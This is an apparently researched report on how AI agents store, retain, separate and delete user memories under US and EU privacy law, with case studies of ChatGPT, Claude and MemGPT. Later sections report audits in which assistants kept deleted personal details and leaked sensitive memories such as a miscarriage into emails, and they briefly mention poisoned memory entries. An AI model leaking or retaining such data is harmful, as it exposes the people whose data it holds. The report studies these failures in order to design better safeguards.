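The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so state laws fill part of the gap. The California Consumer Privacy Act applies mainly to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. It requires their collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. They must also tell people how long they intend to keep each category of information, or how they will decide.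 A business with one undifferentiated memory store would find it difficult to write that notice honestly.

California law lets people have inaccurate personal information corrected. It counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. "Avoids peanuts and most Thai food" would be such an inference, so the user could ask to see it and have it corrected.

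The right to delete is narrower because it covers information that the business collected from the consumer, which arguably excludes the agent's own conclusions. A user could delete the remark about peanuts and still find the line about Thai food in the memory store. Deleting derived items together with their sources would go beyond what the Californian text clearly requires, but it would meet users' expectations and reduce the risk under the GDPR.

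Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to the processing of personal data since April 2026, is stricter. A company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the consumer requested. For sensitive data, including data that a company uses to identify a person's health status, the test is "strictly necessary", even if the consumer consents.

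The argument that personalisation is the service therefore matters more in Maryland than anywhere else. Storing a user's allergy is plausibly strictly necessary if the user asked for an assistant that remembers food restrictions, but not if they asked only for help with spreadsheets, even if they consented to the storage. Maryland's wording also refers to a service requested by the consumer whom the data concerns. Read literally, this makes it hard to justify a lasting record of a friend's allergy, since the friend didn't request the service.

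### What regulators have said about agents with memory

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), is the most detailed official treatment of agent memory so far. It covers organisations that use agents, but not domestic use.

The AEPD describes episodic, semantic and procedural memories, but its advice is mostly about separating what every task needs, what one purpose needs, what one case needs, and what one user has asked the agent to remember. An organisation's options range from a single repository, from which the agent chooses what to use, to a store divided by purpose, by case within each purpose, and by user within each case. The AEPD leaves the choice to the controller, but it treats a lack of separation as a threat in itself. For example, login details that a user supplies for one purpose should not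 be available to another task that requires a login.

One of its examples is a customer-service agent that stores past complaints to answer later ones better. The company should consider whether that memory needs past customers' personal data at all, and whether it may lawfully use one customer's data to handle another's case. It could often keep the lesson, such as "offer a refund when the depot loses a parcel", and drop the name, address and complaint. A procedural memory without personal data avoids both questions, so this is one of the few places where sorting memory by type helps with legal compliance.

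The AEPD recommends strict deletion deadlines for each category of data and periodic removal of outdated entries and unneeded login details. It also suggests letting the organisation or the user switch persistent memory off, altogether or for risky parts of a task. That would keep irrelevant personal data out of the store and stop malicious instructions from persisting there. The AEPD adds that telling the agent in a prompt to ignore its memories is not the same as switching the memory off.

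Activity logs are treated separately, as a "shadow memory". They let an organisation trace what an agent did, but they can also turn into close surveillance of employees or customers. The danger is greatest when one language model serves many purposes, because its logs collect personal data from all of them. For such shared components, the AEPD advises recording each request's origin and type but not its content. The organisation can then keep any necessary content in separate logs for each purpose.

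Neither regulator's document is law. The ICO expressly says its report is not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, and the AEPD presents its measures as options to select according to the risk. Both documents are still good evidence of what a regulator would ask a company after a complaint.

### Duties to keep logs

Other laws require organisations to keep records they might prefer to delete. The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants but not an ordinary assistant that orders lunch.

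The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must make it possible to identify risks and monitor how the system works. The provider that develops the system must keep any logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). The deployer that uses the system has the same duty (European Commission, *Article 26*).

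The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amending law also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data it needs to check their compliance with the Act.

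Suppose that in 2028 an unsuccessful job applicant asks a company to erase everything its recruiting agent stored about them two months earlier. The GDPR exempts data that the company must keep under EU law, which would include logs covered by the AI Act's six-month minimum. But that minimum doesn't apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. The exceptions are circular, and neither law includes a rule for resolving this.

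A sensible solution is to keep the log but remove as much personal content from it as possible. Article 12 requires records of relevant events and specifies detailed contents only for certain biometric identification systems. The recruiting agent's log might record that the agent rejected an application at a certain time under a certain version of the rules, with a reference number in place of the applicant's name. The logging duty doesn't require the company to keep the agent's working notes on the applicant, so the company can delete them.

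Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs, and datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls it a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. After that, the company again needs its own purpose for each additional month it keeps them.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A lawsuit can override a retention rule with little warning. In a litigation hold, a party to an actual or expected lawsuit suspends routine deletion to preserve evidence. OpenAI had to do this on a very large scale in 2025.

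The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company illegally used millions of the newspaper's articles to train models. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". CyberInsider's *US court orders OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT logs indefinitely* reports that the news organisations suing OpenAI had argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to obtain paywalled articles. The judge wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of such evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

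The order covered chats that users had deleted. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, Willison noted with alarm that it also covered supposedly temporary chats and the outputs that paying developers received through OpenAI's API. OpenAI had previously kept those API outputs for only 30 days.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), businesses using ChatGPT Enterprise and universities using ChatGPT Edu were exempt, as were developers with an agreement that OpenAI would retain none of their data. People with free accounts or ordinary paid subscriptions were not exempt.

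The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* reports that OpenAI's chief operating officer called the order an "overreach". The company also argued that the order conflicted with the GDPR. According to Dataconomy, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections and emphasised that its terms of service allowed it to preserve data for legal reasons.

The American court order conflicted with European law because the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law. OpenAI could have pointed to the separate exception for legal claims, but it would have had to argue that it needed to keep millions of unrelated European conversations to defend one copyright case.

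In October 2025, the parties agreed to the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to preserve the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. MLex reports that it also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts. On 22 October, OpenAI said the Times was still demanding the retention of user data from April to September 2025. Chats deleted that summer by people outside the excluded countries could therefore still be stored after the order ended.

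A designer can prepare for such orders. The agreement could exclude European data only because OpenAI could tell which data was European, so region and account type are worth recording with every item. Data under a hold also needs a separate tier. OpenAI stored the preserved chats separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. A hold requires a company to keep evidence, but it is no reason for the agent to keep reading what the user deleted. An accurate deletion notice would also state that a court can delay deletion.

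### Purposes and time limits by tier

The table below applies these duties to an agent with European users. "Law" marks an entry that follows from a statute or court order, and "judgement" marks one that a careful designer could set differently. The purposes are examples. "None" means that no law discussed here sets a minimum, though other laws, such as those on tax or medical records, may.

| Tier | Purpose | Longest justifiable life | Shortest required life |
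|---|---|---|---|
| Notes for the current task | Finish the task | End of the task (judgement) | None |
| Conversation records | Check what someone said | Some months, or longer if the user asks (judgement) | None |
| Preferences and ordinary facts | Personalise a service that the user turned on | Until the item is out of date or the user turns memory off (law) | None |
| Health and other special categories | A use to which the user explicitly agreed | Until the purpose ends or the user withdraws consent (law), with a yearly check (judgement) | None |
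| The agent's inferences | The same purpose as the items behind them | No longer than those items (judgement) | None |
| Details about other people | The task in which they came up | End of that task (judgement) | None |
| Passwords and other login details | One authorised task | End of that task (judgement) | None |
| Procedures without personal data | Do the work correctly | No limit under data-protection law (law) | None |
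| Event logs of a high-risk system | Trace faults and risks | As long as that purpose requires (law), perhaps a year (judgement) | Six months (law, from December 2027 or August 2028) |
| Data under a litigation hold | Preserve evidence | Until the hold ends (law) | Until the hold ends (law) |

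## Setting how long each tier lasts

A time limit has no effect until software enforces it. Many agents clear old text from the context window as a conversation grows, which can look like forgetting even when the text is still stored.

### Out of view but still stored

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that later became Letta. Its main idea comes from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger than it is by moving data between fast memory and disk. The context window corresponds to the fast memory and contains fixed instructions, a small block of key facts that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. Two databases correspond to the disk. Recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage keeps documents and longer notes.

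When the window is about 70% full, the software warns the model, which can then copy important details into the key facts or archival storage. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages from the queue and updates a running summary to cover them. Suppose one of those messages was "I'm allergic to peanuts", and the model didn't copy it and the summary left it out. The message is no longer in the window, but it stays in recall storage indefinitely, where the model can search for it.

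Keeping the full history helps an agent answer questions about past conversations accurately. Packer and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about details from five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary, and 92.5% correctly with MemGPT, which let it search the original messages. The summary had evidently left out much of the information needed to answer.

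Moving a message to recall storage does nothing for privacy, because an attacker or a court can still obtain it. Yet the agent may behave as though the message were gone. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls this "memory blindness", where the agent never looks for a fact because it has no indication that the fact is in storage. For example, the company could still hold a record of a user's peanut allergy while the agent orders that user satay.

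Deleting an item means removing it from every tier, including any copies. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) warns that agents may copy information into summaries, embeddings and caches, where it can remain after the original is deleted. The paper proposes measuring what still leaks from each tier after a deletion, which is a better check than confirming that one database row is gone.

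### Expiry dates and newer facts

An expiry date is the simplest retention rule. The software sets the date when it writes an item, and a routine job deletes the item on that date without calling a model. This rule is also the easiest to defend under the storage limitation principle, because the operator can publish the retention period and an auditor can check it.

Choosing an expiry date is difficult because some facts, such as a peanut allergy, have no natural end the way a hotel booking does. The MaRS design from Alqithami allows a different lifetime for each type of memory, and by default it phases out details about people quickly once those details stop being useful. But a colleague's birthday and nut allergy are both details about people, so a designer would still need exceptions within that type.

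The designer must also decide whether using an item restarts its retention period. If it does, a note that the agent retrieves every week never expires. For sensitive items, it is safer to start the period on the day the user last stated or confirmed the fact, because retrieval shows only that the agent found the note.

A newer fact can also replace an older one. This works well when only one version can be true at a time, as with a home address, but badly when nobody states the change outright, as when a cyclist mentions a broken leg. The newer fact may also be wrong. If the system always keeps the latest statement, an email giving a false account number for a supplier will replace the correct one.

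Memory tests can miss outdated information that an agent should have replaced. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* points out that standard measures check whether an answer contains the right information but not whether it also contains outdated information. If a former vegetarian asks for restaurants and the agent suggests a steakhouse and two meat-free restaurants, the answer could still score well. The page introduces FAMA, a measure that separately scores what should appear and what should not. Three language models act as judges, and their majority verdict agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time.

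### Eviction and decay

A fixed-size store must delete something when it fills up, which is called eviction. Two common rules are to delete the oldest item first or the one that has gone unused the longest. Under either rule, how long an item lasts depends on how much else the user says. The same allergy note might last a week for a talkative user and several years for a quiet one, and neither period is based on why the agent needs the note.

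Decay rules try to be more selective by giving each item a score that falls with time and rises with use. Several agent memories take their formula from psychology. *Memory Bear AI* (2025), for example, adapts one from ACT-R, the cognitive architecture. ACT-R calls the score base-level activation:

B = ln(Σ t_j^(−d))

Here t_j is the time since the jth occasion the item came up, d controls how fast the effect of each occasion fades, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula adds up the faded effects and takes the logarithm of the total. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* gives 0.5 as the default for d, so each occasion counts for one divided by the square root of its age.

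Suppose a user mentioned a peanut allergy once, 100 days ago. Measured in days, the sum is 1/√100, or 0.1, and the score is ln(0.1) = −2.30. The same user has ordered the same lunch on each of the last five days. That sum is 1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.50 + 0.45, or about 3.23, and the score is about 1.17. (Measuring in seconds would lower both scores by 5.68. The ranking would stay the same, but a designer would have to change any cut-off.)

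The score is meant to track the logarithm of the odds that an item will come up again. By that measure, the odds for the lunch order are about 32 times those for the allergy, which is quite a reasonable prediction. But if the user never mentions either again, the allergy's score will always be lower, because every lunch order is more recent than the one mention of the allergy. A store that deletes its lowest-scoring items will therefore delete the allergy first.

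*Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory* (Brasoveanu, 2015) quotes the argument behind the formula, made by John Anderson and Lael Schooler in 1991, that a memory stops being worth considering when C > pG, where C is the cost of considering it, p is the probability of needing it, and G is the gain from retrieving it. Base-level activation estimates only p, so it leaves out the cost and the gain. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of needing the lunch order tomorrow and a 1% chance of needing the allergy, but retrieving the allergy would be 1,000 times as valuable. The expected gain from the allergy is then 20 times that from the lunch order, despite the allergy's low score.

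How often and how recently a memory has been used is also a poor measure of its sensitivity. If a user has mentioned a counselling appointment once a week for five weeks, most recently yesterday, the appointment scores about 0.70. A decay rule would keep it long after deleting the record of the allergy, although the user might prefer the opposite.

Some systems build this confusion into their definition of importance. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes importance scores that combine an item's age with how often the agent has retrieved it. Other methods also use meaning or emotional weight. This helps with some items, but emotional weight can miss an allergy, which people often mention without any emotion.

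The shape of the decay curve also matters for facts that rarely come up. *FadeMem* (2026) models forgetting as exponential decay, in which an item loses the same fraction of its strength in each equal period. Brasoveanu shows that a power curve, with a steep early drop and a long tail, better fits Hermann Ebbinghaus's measurements of human forgetting. With a 30-day half-life, exponential decay reduces the strength of a single mention to about 0.1 after 100 days, as does ACT-R's power curve. After a year, the strength is 0.05 under the power curve and 0.0002 under exponential decay.

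A designer can soften decay by varying its rate. *CAMeR* (2026) lists Oblivion as an agent memory that applies the same exponential rate to every item. *FadeMem* adjusts the rate for each item's relevance, frequency of use, and patterns over time. That is better, but a recorded allergy still needs a separate mark that exempts it from decay, because none of those signals measures the harm of forgetting it.

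In ACT-R, a low score makes retrieving a memory slower and less likely, but a related topic can raise the memory's total activation again. A request for lunch could therefore bring back the memory of the allergy, which couldn't happen if that memory had been deleted. *Memory Bear AI* first moves low-scoring items into a "pending-forget" state, and a designer could use a stage like that to check for health and safety facts before deleting anything.

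### A simulated test of six policies

The sensitivity scores in MaRS run from 0 to 1, and each item also has a cost, usually its length in tokens. When the store goes over budget, the design can rank items by

score = (usefulness − λ × sensitivity) / cost

and delete those with the lowest scores. The number λ sets how heavily sensitivity counts. Unlike ACT-R's formula, this one accounts for sensitivity, but it treats sensitivity as a reason to delete. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two notes have the same length. An allergy with usefulness 0.5 and sensitivity 0.8 scores 0.1 before the division by cost, and a taste for jazz with usefulness 0.3 and sensitivity 0.1 scores 0.25. The store would delete the allergy and keep the jazz.

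Early deletion suits a passing remark about a friend's divorce, but for an allergy it is better to restrict who can read the note. MaRS lets users pin an item to protect it, but they have to realise that the item is at risk.

Alqithami compared six forgetting policies with a benchmark called FiFA, short for "Forgetful but Faithful Agent". Each policy was tested with five memory budgets, from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, and ten random seeds per budget, for 300 runs in total. The simulated agents took part in scenarios such as social gatherings, group projects and crises. In the composite score, coherent conversation and completed goals counted for 25% each, accuracy about people for 20%, and privacy and cost for 15% each.

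The paper's abstract reports that a hybrid policy did best, with a composite score of about 0.911. But in the detailed results, random deletion ranks first and the hybrid ranks last among the five policies with published scores.

| Policy | What it removes | Composite | Goals completed | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drop | Items at random | 0.635 | 0.078 | 0.722 |
| First in, first out | The oldest items | 0.602 | 0.061 | 0.752 |
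| Priority decay | Items that rank low on type, recency and use | 0.601 | 0.071 | 0.737 |
| Least recently used | Items unused for longest | 0.590 | 0.058 | 0.780 |
| Hybrid | Stale items, then repetitive events (which it summarises), then low-value and sensitive items | 0.589 | 0.069 | 0.768 |

The sixth policy, which replaces groups of similar events with a summary, has no scores in the published ranking.

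The figure of 0.911 cannot come from these results, because the hybrid completed so few goals that even perfect scores on every other component would have given it a composite of only about 0.77. Alqithami argues that the hybrid would rise in the ranking if completed goals counted for more. It would overtake the two policies based only on age or last use, but random deletion beat it on goals and on every other component except privacy.

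Alqithami suggests that random deletion may have helped by stopping agents from repeatedly retrieving the same stale, contradictory fragments. The scoring also helped, because FiFA checks accuracy about people only when an agent mentions them. An agent that has forgotten everyone and mentions no one can therefore get full marks. Agents completed less than 8% of the weighted goals under every policy, so the results are weak evidence about which policy would keep a real assistant useful.

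FiFA's privacy score is one minus the ratio of violations to opportunities for a violation. An opportunity arises when someone asks for sensitive information or it is otherwise likely to come up, including after its expiry date. Violations include disclosing the information, keeping it beyond its declared limit, and ignoring a user's wish to delete it. The best policy scored 0.780, so violations still occurred in 22% of these cases. The differences between policies could be due to chance (p = 0.485), so there is no good evidence that the hybrid policy's special treatment of sensitive items improved privacy.

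The score also combines things that a designer should measure separately. Keeping a diagnosis in memory too long requires a different fix from revealing it to a caterer.

Increasing the budget sixteenfold, to 32,000 tokens, made no significant difference to any of the five component measures. Alqithami attributes this to the model receiving only a small selection of memories at a time, however large the store. The result modestly supports keeping less, although 32,000 tokens is still a small store by current standards.

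A simulation like this cannot show whether people would miss what the agent forgot or mind what it kept. The scenarios cover hours or days, so they can't establish whether the agent should keep a preference for six months or two years. Alqithami also notes that real users change their privacy preferences and leave long gaps between conversations, and that the tests were mainly in English and reflected Western norms. The benchmark used language models, supported by automatic checks, to judge coherence. A trial with real users would need to record when forgetting a fact caused harm and when users were unhappy to see an old fact again.

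### Dreaming in ChatGPT

Consolidation ends an item's lifetime by merging it into something else. The largest deployed example is OpenAI's "dreaming," a background process that reads across a user's past chats and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers. The first version, in April 2025, supplemented the list of saved memories. OpenAI says the version it released in June 2026 is good enough to work without that list.

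The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT's new system writes a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. When a trip ends, for example, the system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". ChatGPT can then stop recommending Singapore restaurants to someone who has returned to California.

OpenAI tested three abilities. For factual recall, it asked questions that depended on something the user had said before, such as which camera they owned. The 2024 system succeeded 41.5% of the time, the 2025 system 67.9% and the 2026 system 82.8%, according to The Decoder. For preferences, the tests included checking whether a vegetarian who asked for meal ideas got vegetarian ones, and the score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. For staying current, it used requests whose right answer changes over time, and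 the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

These gains are large, and they address a weakness of the old list, whose entries went out of date as users' lives changed. ChatGPT still answers about a quarter of the time-sensitive requests wrongly. The three scores come from OpenAI's own tests, which measure whether memory improves ChatGPT's replies. None of them measures whether the profile contains things that ChatGPT should have forgotten.

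In the Singapore example, the rewritten note is accurate, but it turns a temporary plan into a lasting record of where the user has been. If the note had carried an expiry date, the system would have deleted it when the trip ended. A system could similarly change "You have a counselling appointment on Tuesday" to "You had counselling in June 2026" and receive full marks for keeping its memory current.

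### Combining a fresh profile with dated entries

A fixed entry such as "Allergic to peanuts (user, 3 March 2026)" has a known source and start date. The software can give it an expiry date or exempt it from automatic deletion. A profile sentence such as "You like quick lunches and are careful about food" might draw on a dozen chats, so it has no single start date. When one of those chats expires, the software may be unable to tell which words depended on it. Merging chats into a profile can also hide who made a claim.

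Still, knowing where an entry came from doesn't make it true. The 2024 list had separate entries and the worst recall of the three systems. An outdated entry also does harm until someone notices it, and few users will regularly remove old entries from a long list. OpenAI now offers a summary page for corrections, but automatic updating spares people much of that work.

Summaries can also improve privacy. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* found that summarising memories substantially reduced how much private information an attacker could extract, with a small loss of personalisation. An operator that keeps every original message beside the summary loses much of this benefit, because an attacker who reaches the originals can read the private details the summary left out.

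Designers can get most of the advantages of both by having the software keep short, dated entries as the lasting record and regularly rebuild the profile from those that remain. When an entry expires, its contents disappear from the profile at the next rebuild.

Each rebuild has to start from the entries and ignore the previous profile. In MemGPT, by contrast, the model writes each new version of its running summary from the previous summary and the latest batch of removed messages, so a detail can pass from one version to the next long after its source has gone. Rebuilding from the entries takes more computing, but the amount needed is falling. OpenAI cut the computing needed to provide dreaming to free users by a factor of about five.

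Each tier needs its own rule for when to delete an item, and some events should never trigger deletion. The following rules are one reasonable set for a consumer assistant.

| Tier | What ends an item's life | What should not end it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes for the current task | The task finishes | A full context window, while the task still needs the note |
| Allergies and other safety facts | The user corrects or withdraws the fact, or declines to renew it at a yearly check | Disuse, or lack of space |
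| Ordinary preferences | The user states a new preference, or a long period passes without use | One exception, such as buying cake for a friend |
| Plans and bookings | The event passes | A change of plan that comes only from outside content |
| Conversation records | A fixed expiry date arrives | Lack of space, before that date |
| Standing instructions | The user or operator withdraws them | Disuse, or automatic merging |
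| The profile | The software rebuilds it from the surviving entries | Nothing, since the software can always rebuild it |

If the user ignores the yearly check on a safety fact, such as an allergy, the agent should by default ask again before its next food order, since the user may no longer have the allergy or may not have seen the message. If the user has left the service, the operator no longer needs the fact and should delete it.

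## Keeping sensitive information apart

A user with epilepsy may want an agent to remember the diagnosis for years but never mention it to an employer. An expiry date only controls how long the diagnosis is kept, so the designer also needs a barrier between the diagnosis and tasks that don't need it. The designer can prevent the software from saving the diagnosis, store it in a compartment that only some conversations can access, or store it with everything else and have the software decide at each request whether to show it to the model.

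| Mechanism | What a thief or a court could get from the memory store | What happens when the software misjudges an item |
|---|---|---|
| Never save it | Nothing | The item slips into the ordinary store, or the agent loses something useful |
| Keep it in a compartment | The item | Every conversation can see it, or the conversation that needs it can't |
| Withhold it at recall | The item | One message leaks it or one answer is worse, and the next request gets a new decision |

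### Refusing to save and refusing to show

Goel and colleagues built a governance layer, software that sits between an agent and its memory system and applies two separate sets of rules. A retention policy checks each item before storage and drops anything the user has prohibited. A recall policy applies later, to items that a search has found, and can withhold them. Under the retention policy "Do not retain the user's health information", a medication schedule never enters the store, whereas a recall policy would leave it in the store and only withhold it.

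A test of retention policies in MilaMem used 96 short facts in twelve categories, including health, finance, pets and travel, and twelve policies that each banned one category. Every fact was tested under every policy, so a fact about a pet was banned once and allowed eleven times. A filter that only reacted to sensitive-sounding text would therefore fail. With no policy in force, MilaMem could later recall every fact. With the policies on, it recalled at most 15.6% of the banned facts and 84.5% of the permitted ones.

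Those error rates are similar, but permitted facts far outnumbered banned ones. For an average policy, the filter let through at most about one of the eight banned facts and removed about 14 of the 88 permitted ones. Roughly two-thirds of the facts it removed were ones the user had allowed.

Real remarks are harder to judge than these test sentences, each of which contained one fact from one category. The filter also saves or discards each item whole. If a user says, "I'm seeing the neurologist on Tuesday, so move the team meeting to Wednesday," it must either save the neurologist appointment along with the meeting change or lose the new meeting time. Goel and colleagues suggest that a later version could remove one fact and keep the rest.

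### What Claude saves

As of August 2026, Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has memory on by default for individual accounts, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It saves everyday context such as the user's job, projects, working style, and the people and places in their life. It saves information about health, race, religion, politics, gender identity and similar topics only if the user turns on the setting "Include sensitive topics in memory". It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks, and it tells the user when it refuses for this reason.

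The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice offering an opt-in setting. Turning the setting on affects only later conversations. Once it is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves a sensitive item, and doesn't save the item if an old version of the mobile app can't display the notice. Turning the setting off removes the sensitive items already in memory, so the software must be able to tell which items those are. This design comes close to giving people the real choice that regulators want them to have over special-category data.

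A single setting controls whether Claude can remember sensitive information, whatever the topic. A peanut allergy is health information, so Claude presumably won't remember it by default, and a user who turns the setting on for the allergy also allows Claude to save their politics and religion. A separate setting for each topic would solve this.

Anthropic doesn't explain its choice of permanently banned items. The ban on account and ID numbers is easy to justify, because they can do great harm if the wrong person gets them and the user can look them up again in seconds. The ban on account numbers should also stop Claude from remembering a false one from an email about a supplier. The ban on immigration status is harder to justify, because someone in the middle of a long visa application will have to explain their status again in every new conversation.

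The rules also apply only to the memory feature. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats as well, and Anthropic lists no exception for sensitive topics. A diagnosis that Claude declined to remember could come back through a search. In company accounts, the owner has to allow sensitive topics and each employee has to opt in. Owners can't view an employee's individual memories in the product, but administrators can export memory data, so the employer may still be able to see this tier.

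*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports an audit of five assistants in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two users with 83 kinds of personal detail and worked the details into ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chats and checked what each assistant's memory still held. ChatGPT had stored 67 of the 83 kinds and Claude had stored 26. Claude kept no identifiers, such as phone or passport numbers, but it kept every kind of financial detail, including income and credit score. The results for Claude predate the August rules, which name account numbers but not income.

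Identifiers had the strongest protection across the assistants, and Jarin and colleagues conclude that safeguards aimed at identifiers do not protect details about health, sex or major life events. One likely reason is that software can recognise a passport number by its format, but has to understand a sentence like "I haven't had a drink since March" to know that it may concern addiction.

### How ChatGPT Health lost its separate memory

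In ChatGPT Health, users could connect medical records and fitness apps to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026), Health had its own chats, files and memories, which would "never flow back" into ordinary chats. OpenAI said it separated them because health data is sensitive. ChatGPT could still use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent house move, when answering a health question.

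The boundary depended on where the user typed. If someone mentioned epilepsy in an ordinary chat, the diagnosis was already outside the Health compartment, and ChatGPT could only suggest moving the conversation there.

In early June 2026, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* still promised the same separation. But by early November, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* said that users could ask about their connected records anywhere in ChatGPT, and that conversations using those records could create memories that personalise later chats. The change probably came by September, when OpenAI changed the default permissions for new health connections. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, confirms the new memory rule.

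OpenAI doesn't say in these documents why it ended the separation, but convenience is a plausible motive. The November help page describes benefits of the new design, such as understanding health information in context without repeatedly explaining the same details. One of its examples is finding a restaurant that can accommodate an allergy. Under the January design, an ordinary chat about restaurants could not have used an allergy recorded only in Health.

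OpenAI has in effect moved much of the protection from where information is stored to when it is used. Before ChatGPT takes an action in another connected app that could disclose health information, OpenAI says extra safeguards check that the disclosure matches the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation. ChatGPT still does not create memories directly from synced records, although it can create one from a conversation about a blood test.

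The rules on training changed too. In its early November help page, OpenAI said that it did not train its foundation models on conversations that used connected health data, whatever the user's settings. Under the notice of 19 November, OpenAI may use those conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings, but it still does not train its foundation models on the synced records. OpenAI's stated reason is to make ChatGPT a better health assistant.

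An operator can change a compartment's boundaries whenever it changes its policy, so it matters what happens to the information already inside. OpenAI handled this well by putting people's earlier Health chats and files in a separate project that keeps the original restrictions, so their old memories stayed out of ordinary chats.

### Separating by project

Users who still want to keep health information separate can create a project with project-only memory, which OpenAI suggests for this purpose. Unlike the January design, this also stops the health project from using details about the house move from an ordinary chat. ChatGPT's locked chats are closer to the January design. They can use regular memory, but OpenAI says that messages sent while a chat is locked do not personalise other chats. Claude automatically gives every project its own memory.

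Separating memories by project requires no classifier, because the user decides what belongs together. This suits a lawyer with several clients or someone looking after a sick parent. For questions about another person's health, OpenAI recommends a separate account or a project with project-only memory.

A project boundary gives no protection inside the project. If a user drafts a letter to an employer in the same project as their epilepsy notes, the model can use the notes in the letter. The boundary limits which chats can refer to the information, but not what OpenAI stores. OpenAI warns organisations with regulated health workspaces not to enter protected health information when using its newer memory system, even in a project with project-only memory.

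Splitting up memories can also make them harder to understand. Hannoon and colleagues describe a test profile that introduces the user as Troy and later refers to him only as "he" in a memory about his girlfriend. If the software puts that memory in a different compartment, the model may receive it without the text that identifies "he" as Troy. Each memory needs to make sense by itself before the software moves it.

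### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, an idea the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is a better guide to separating sensitive information than sorting by topic. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Sorting by topic misses this difference because it treats epilepsy as equally sensitive whether the recipient is a caterer or a neurologist who needs to know about it.

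Judging a disclosure this way requires knowing whom the information concerns, who is sending it, who will receive it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the person shared it. A "health" label on a stored item identifies only the kind of information. The recipient is unknown until a request arrives, which is the main argument for deciding at recall whether to disclose an item.

The terms of sharing can matter more to people than the recipient does. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes a study in which 300 ChatGPT users judged whether various disclosures were appropriate. Safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did.

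### Do models respect the setting?

CIMemories, a 2025 test by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, gives a model a fictional user's profile and a task, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord, with each detail labelled as appropriate or inappropriate to share for that task. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used this test on models that had received extra training on harmless material. The extra training had made them worse at distinguishing necessary details from inappropriate ones. A model trained to be more helpful might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A routine update can therefore weaken a privacy barrier that relies only on the model's own judgement.

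Hannoon and colleagues point out that CIMemories is difficult to reproduce because many labels are missing from the released data. Goel and colleagues used a different synthetic dataset for the messages to outsiders in HEAMS, with 729 emails and chat messages to draft.

The results show why helpfulness and privacy should be scored together. HippoRAG, a memory system that searches a network of linked facts, produced helpful messages in 95% of tasks but leaked something in 72%. An agent with no memory wrote a helpful message without a leak in 33% of tasks. Every memory system without a recall policy scored lower on this combined measure, from 23% to 31%, because leaks outweighed the gain in helpfulness.

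The recall policy that Goel and colleagues added to MilaMem raised its combined score from 31% to 46%. But it also removed some details that the agent should have included, and the share of appropriate details that reached the message fell from 63% to 57%. These figures depend on the dataset's labels, which the researchers did not check independently, and on AI judges, which they did not compare with human judges.

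An assistant can leak sensitive details from its memory into the emails it sends. Jarin and colleagues filled the memory of Gemini, Google's assistant, with an invented user's details and then had it send emails. Of the 83 kinds of detail, 59 appeared in at least one email even though nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. The leaked details included surgery after a miscarriage and a family's rejection of a gay son or daughter. The researchers designed the prompts to draw such details out, so the result shows that these leaks can happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

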